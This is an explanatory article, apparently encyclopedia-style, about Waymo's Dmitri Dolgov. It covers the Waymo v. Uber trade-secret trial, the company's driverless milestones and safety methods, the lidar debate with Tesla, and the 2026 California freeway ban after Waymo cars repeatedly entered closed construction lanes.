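The lidar work eventually brought Dolgov into court. Levandowski, one of Dolgov's co-authors on the Junior paper, left Google in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that August. According to Fortune's *Waymo v. Uber* (2018), Waymo sued both companies in February 2017 for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets. When the trial opened in San Francisco on 5 February 2018, eight alleged trade secrets were at issue, and BuzzFeed News reported that they centered on lidar.

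Dolgov testified on the second day. CNN (2018) reported that a Google investigator told the court the same day that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 files before he quit. Uber's lawyer, Arturo Gonzalez, repeatedly asked Dolgov whether there had been any "a-ha moments" behind the technology and whether its inventors had received bonuses or special treatment. Dolgov said he was familiar with only two of the eight secrets and could not recall any "Hallelujah" moments or special recognition for the inventors.

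Gonzalez was trying to convince the jury that the secrets were not special inventions. Dolgov's answers may have helped him a little, but a design that engineers reached through many small improvements can still be a trade secret. Broadly, US law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The testimony reveals more about Dolgov's role. If Dolgov, the vice president of engineering, knew only two of the eight secrets, he probably did not design most of the lidar technology in dispute.

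Korosec (2018), in *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*, reported that the companies settled on 9 February, just before the fifth day of the trial, so the jury never gave a verdict. Uber would pay in shares worth $245 million, according to PLI's *Uber to Pay Waymo $245 million to Settle Dispute*. Uber agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its cars but denied ever using any, and the settlement did not establish whether it had.

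Levandowski was not a defendant in that case. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one criminal charge of stealing a trade secret. The charge concerned an internal document for tracking the project's goals and progress, not a lidar design. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

### Removing the driver

When Michigan Engineer asked Dolgov whether there had been a moment when he knew the project would succeed, he said his confidence had grown through a series of milestones. The first he named was a 2015 ride in Austin, Texas, by Steve Mahan, a friend of the project who is legally blind. Mahan travelled alone on public streets in one of Google's small cars without a steering wheel or pedals, with no police or other escort vehicles. Dolgov called it the world's first fully autonomous ride on public streets for a member of the public. It was still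 a demonstration. Dolgov told the podcast that the car followed a fixed route and that the team made the trip only a few times.

The second milestone was the start of regular driverless operation near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2017. The cars drove 100 miles on the first day. Dolgov later described them as having "no human behind the wheel", but he said on the podcast that the driver's seat was empty for only some of those miles. On many of the rides, somebody who could not take control sat in the driver's seat because Waymo did not want to appear on YouTube and Twitter the same day. Dolgov thought the distance mattered less than the fact that the driverless trips continued afterward.

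Waymo opened a commercial service in Phoenix, Waymo One, in December 2018, still relying on safety drivers. In 2019 it began offering rides without them to a limited group of early users. Dolgov gave several interviews that year about the remaining work. In TechCrunch's *The road ahead for Waymo*, the transcript of a stage interview from July, he said that there were more than one or two challenges left. Weather was one of them. In Inverse's *Waymo CTO Dmitri Dolgov on Dust Storms, Lidar, Tesla, and Expansion*, he pointed out that a Phoenix dust storm affects cameras, lidars and radars differently, which is a reason to carry all three. Engineers call this stage of improving reliability "chasing nines". Going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine out of ten remaining failures, although most passengers would never notice the difference.

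Dolgov's third milestone came on 8 October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless rides in Phoenix to the public. Passengers paid for the rides and could travel between almost any two points in an area larger than San Francisco. Waymo did not have enough cars to meet demand. The service also exposed problems that no test of driving skill would have revealed. On the podcast, Dolgov described a car that stopped at the nearest available point to its passenger's destination, but on the far side of a row of cacti. The passenger had to walk around a parking lot in 110-degree heat (43°C).

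People still helped the cars from a distance. Dolgov said that Waymo did not steer them remotely, and that each car made every urgent or safety-critical decision itself. But a car at a confusing scene, such as an accident site, could contact a human assistant, who could confirm its plan or explain the situation. He did not say how often this happened, which would help show how independent the cars were. Six months after the service opened, Krafcik stepped down, and Dolgov and Tekedra Mawakana took over as co-CEOs.

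## Co-CEO of Waymo since 2021

Waymo announced on 2 April 2021 that Krafcik was stepping down and that Dolgov, the chief technology officer, and Mawakana, the chief operating officer, would succeed him jointly. They kept roughly the same division of work, with Dolgov leading on technology and Mawakana on business operations. According to Waymo's current biography of him, Dolgov is responsible for overall company strategy, with a primary focus on developing and deploying the Waymo Driver, the company's name for its combined self-driving hardware and software.

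When they took over, Waymo carried paying passengers only around Phoenix. It opened its service to the general public in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. When Michigan Engineer interviewed Dolgov in June 2025, the company was providing more than 250,000 rides a week. In March 2026, he appeared on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The notes to the episode, *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, mention nearly 500,000 rides a week in ten cities.

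In November 2026 Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week. By then it had 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The ride figure is only a lower limit, so it is hard to tell whether growth slowed after March or Waymo just stopped updating the number.

The best evidence for the size of the fleet comes from Waymo's safety recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,871 vehicles built up to May 2026. The whole fleet may be larger, because the recall included only cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. A second recall, in November, covered 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took this to be every Waymo car in the country. If so,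 the average car completes about 16 rides a day.

### Why Dolgov avoids dates for Level 5

Dolgov told Michigan Engineer that a simpler way to think about autonomy than the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels is to ask whether a car needs a human driver behind the wheel. "Everything else is nuance," he said. He expected advances in AI to gradually extend the areas and conditions in which Waymo's cars can drive. But Level 5 would include remote mountain roads and extreme winter weather, and he said the real challenge was "building confidence that the technology can reliably manage any situation", rather than the technology's capabilities.

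Such confidence is slow to build, which is a good reason for not naming a year. Fatal crashes are rare. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, and even a fleet with no deaths would have to cover about 250 million miles before its owner could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. By then engineers would have changed the software many times, and the miles would be little evidence of how safe the cars were on roads or in weather they hadn't driven in.

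### How Waymo decides that its cars are ready

Waymo cannot wait to collect data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving before each change, so it has to judge most of the risk in advance. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the remaining risk is acceptably low but not zero. Waymo does not base the decision on any single measure. An internal steering committee and an internal Safety Board check that the remaining risk stays in line with preset targets, and the company uses crash data collected after deployment to check whether its predictions were right.

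Publishing the criteria makes them easier to question, and Waymo noted that the industry has no agreed method. But Waymo applies its own criteria to its own cars, and an outsider cannot easily check the result. The post quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, not Dolgov.

On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov discussed one source of evidence, the "simulation" and "critic" models that Waymo uses to train its AI. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes them more fully. The driving software, the simulator and the critic all come from one large model. Part of it combines data from cameras, lidar and radar to work out what is around the car. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A third part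 predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths.

These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains big "teacher" versions first and then smaller "students" that learn to reproduce their behaviour. The students improve in a cycle:

1. The critic searches records of real driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better way to handle each situation and trains the driving software on it.
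3. The simulator tests the new version, and the critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the software if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The driving software also trains in simulation through reinforcement learning, receiving rewards and penalties for its actions. Dolgov traces the state-action value function, a concept from this field, back to his thesis.

Other software in the car checks the main model's proposed path before the car follows it. For this check, the model has to produce an explicit description of objects and roads as well as a path. A pure "end-to-end" system, which turns sensor data directly into driving, has no such description to check. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), an August interview, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that growing reliance on such systems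 introduces risks. He said that even the best AI models still "hallucinate", and that a car on the road cannot try again when that happens.

The argument for a separate check is convincing, but Waymo's checks are not fully independent of what they check, because the driver, simulator and critic share an underlying model. The company presents this as a strength, since one improvement can help all three, but it could also give them the same weaknesses. If the shared model does not recognise a row of cones as a closed lane, the car may drive through the cones and the critic may fail to flag the error.

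### Cameras, lidar and Tesla

On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov also argued that self-driving cars still need lidar, and that cars that require human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis. Tesla takes the opposite approach on both points. It relies on cameras and sells customers a supervised system that it hopes to improve until nobody has to watch the road.

The argument for using several kinds of sensor is that they fail in different ways, a point Dolgov had made about dust storms in 2019. Cameras capture signs and colours, but software has to infer distances from their images. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark. Radar measures speed well and works better in fog and dust.

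Tesla also has serious arguments for relying on cameras. People drive with their eyes, so cameras should be enough in principle if the software is good enough. Cameras are also cheap, so Tesla can fit them to every car it sells and collect data on rare situations from millions of customers. In August 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because the software has to choose between conflicting sensor readings.

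The comparison with human eyes is weaker than it looks, because human drivers also have a human brain, and a robotaxi is supposed to drive better than they do. Disagreement between sensors is a real engineering problem, but removing a sensor only hides the disagreement and doesn't correct the camera's errors. The argument from cost and data is the strongest. Waymo has made its lidars much cheaper, but a company with millions of cars on the road will still come across more odd situations than one with a few thousand.

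The dispute about supervision depends on how rare failures have to be. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives about that far in a year would think it nearly perfect, but a fleet that drives a million miles a week with nobody at the wheel would have 100 such failures in that time. A good supervised car may therefore be far from ready to work as a robotaxi. This does not prove Dolgov's prediction that gradual improvement will "never" get it there, and Tesla could still show that he is wrong.

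### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main evidence for its safety is a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, gave the latest figures, which cover more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo's reduction | Crashes for every 100 with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 18 |
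| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 5 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93% | 7 |

Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. It counts its own crashes from the reports it has to file with the federal regulator, and takes the human rate from police records for the areas where it operates. It then adjusts the human rate for crashes that people never report and for differences in where its cars drive.

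For injuries in general, the differences are too large to attribute to chance. But Waymo chose the method and did the calculation, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers as well as careful ones. That average is a fair standard for judging whether robotaxis make a city safer, though a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. At the national average rate, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 270 million miles, too few for a firm comparison of deaths. The figures are also weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo carried the public for only about six months of the period.

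Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection, telling Fortune that people expect robots to be better than humans and that a driverless car has "gotta be magnitudes safer" to win them over. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo meets the standard for serious injuries, where its rate is a twentieth of the rate for human drivers, but not for injuries overall, where its rate is between a sixth and a fifth of theirs.

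Reimer mainly criticized how companies present the technology. Remote staff can help a car in difficulty, so people may still play a part in the driving when the driver's seat is empty. He thought companies would earn more trust by being open about such limitations instead of treating the cars as a finished product. Dolgov himself had described this remote help in his 2020 podcast interview.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

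Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and eventually offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its July filing to NHTSA lists 13 cases in which cars drove into construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, and the company stopped freeway driving again.

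Waymo gave two possible causes in the filing. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a far more complicated version of the weighting problem Dolgov worked on in 2008 for his parking planner.

The Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. This meant a software update, which Waymo could install itself because it owns the cars. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when a car might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and gradually restored freeway rides for passengers from late July.

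The problem returned in the autumn. Citing the recall documents, Rivers reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, probably one of the eight incidents. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo updated its software that day to keep its cars away from closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

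On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, cited the department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, as saying it did so because the cars had kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them, despite the restriction and corrections that followed the May incidents. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told the Associated Press that it had suspended freeway rides in all five markets on the same day as the ban (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, ABC News, 2026). The public learned of the order on 17 November.

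Two days later Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, federal number 26E086. It covers the fifth and sixth generations of the Waymo Driver and is based on the 11 times its cars entered closed lanes in October and November. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the meantime it is keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, but it had already finished the software update for that recall.

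Waymo said that none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or an injury, and a spokesperson described the recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Even if both statements are true, they don't answer the DMV. A car that drives past road workers without hitting anyone still puts them in danger. Recalls to correct software may well be routine, but Waymo had tried three corrections in seven months, and after each one cars had again driven into closed lanes.

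The replies came from unnamed spokespeople, and Dolgov seems to have made no public comment. The events bear on his earlier statements, though. They do little to support Tesla's case against lidar, because Waymo's July filing attributed the failures to recognition and priorities and did not mention conflicting sensors. They fit less well with his view that the real challenge is confidence, not capability. Staying out of a lane closed with cones is a basic driving skill, and the cars failed at it on freeways Waymo had judged them ready for.

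Waymo's robotaxis were still off the freeways on 30 November, as reported in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). The California order has no end date and will stay in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and safely respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. At the start of December, Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, while its robotaxis carried passengers on ordinary streets.
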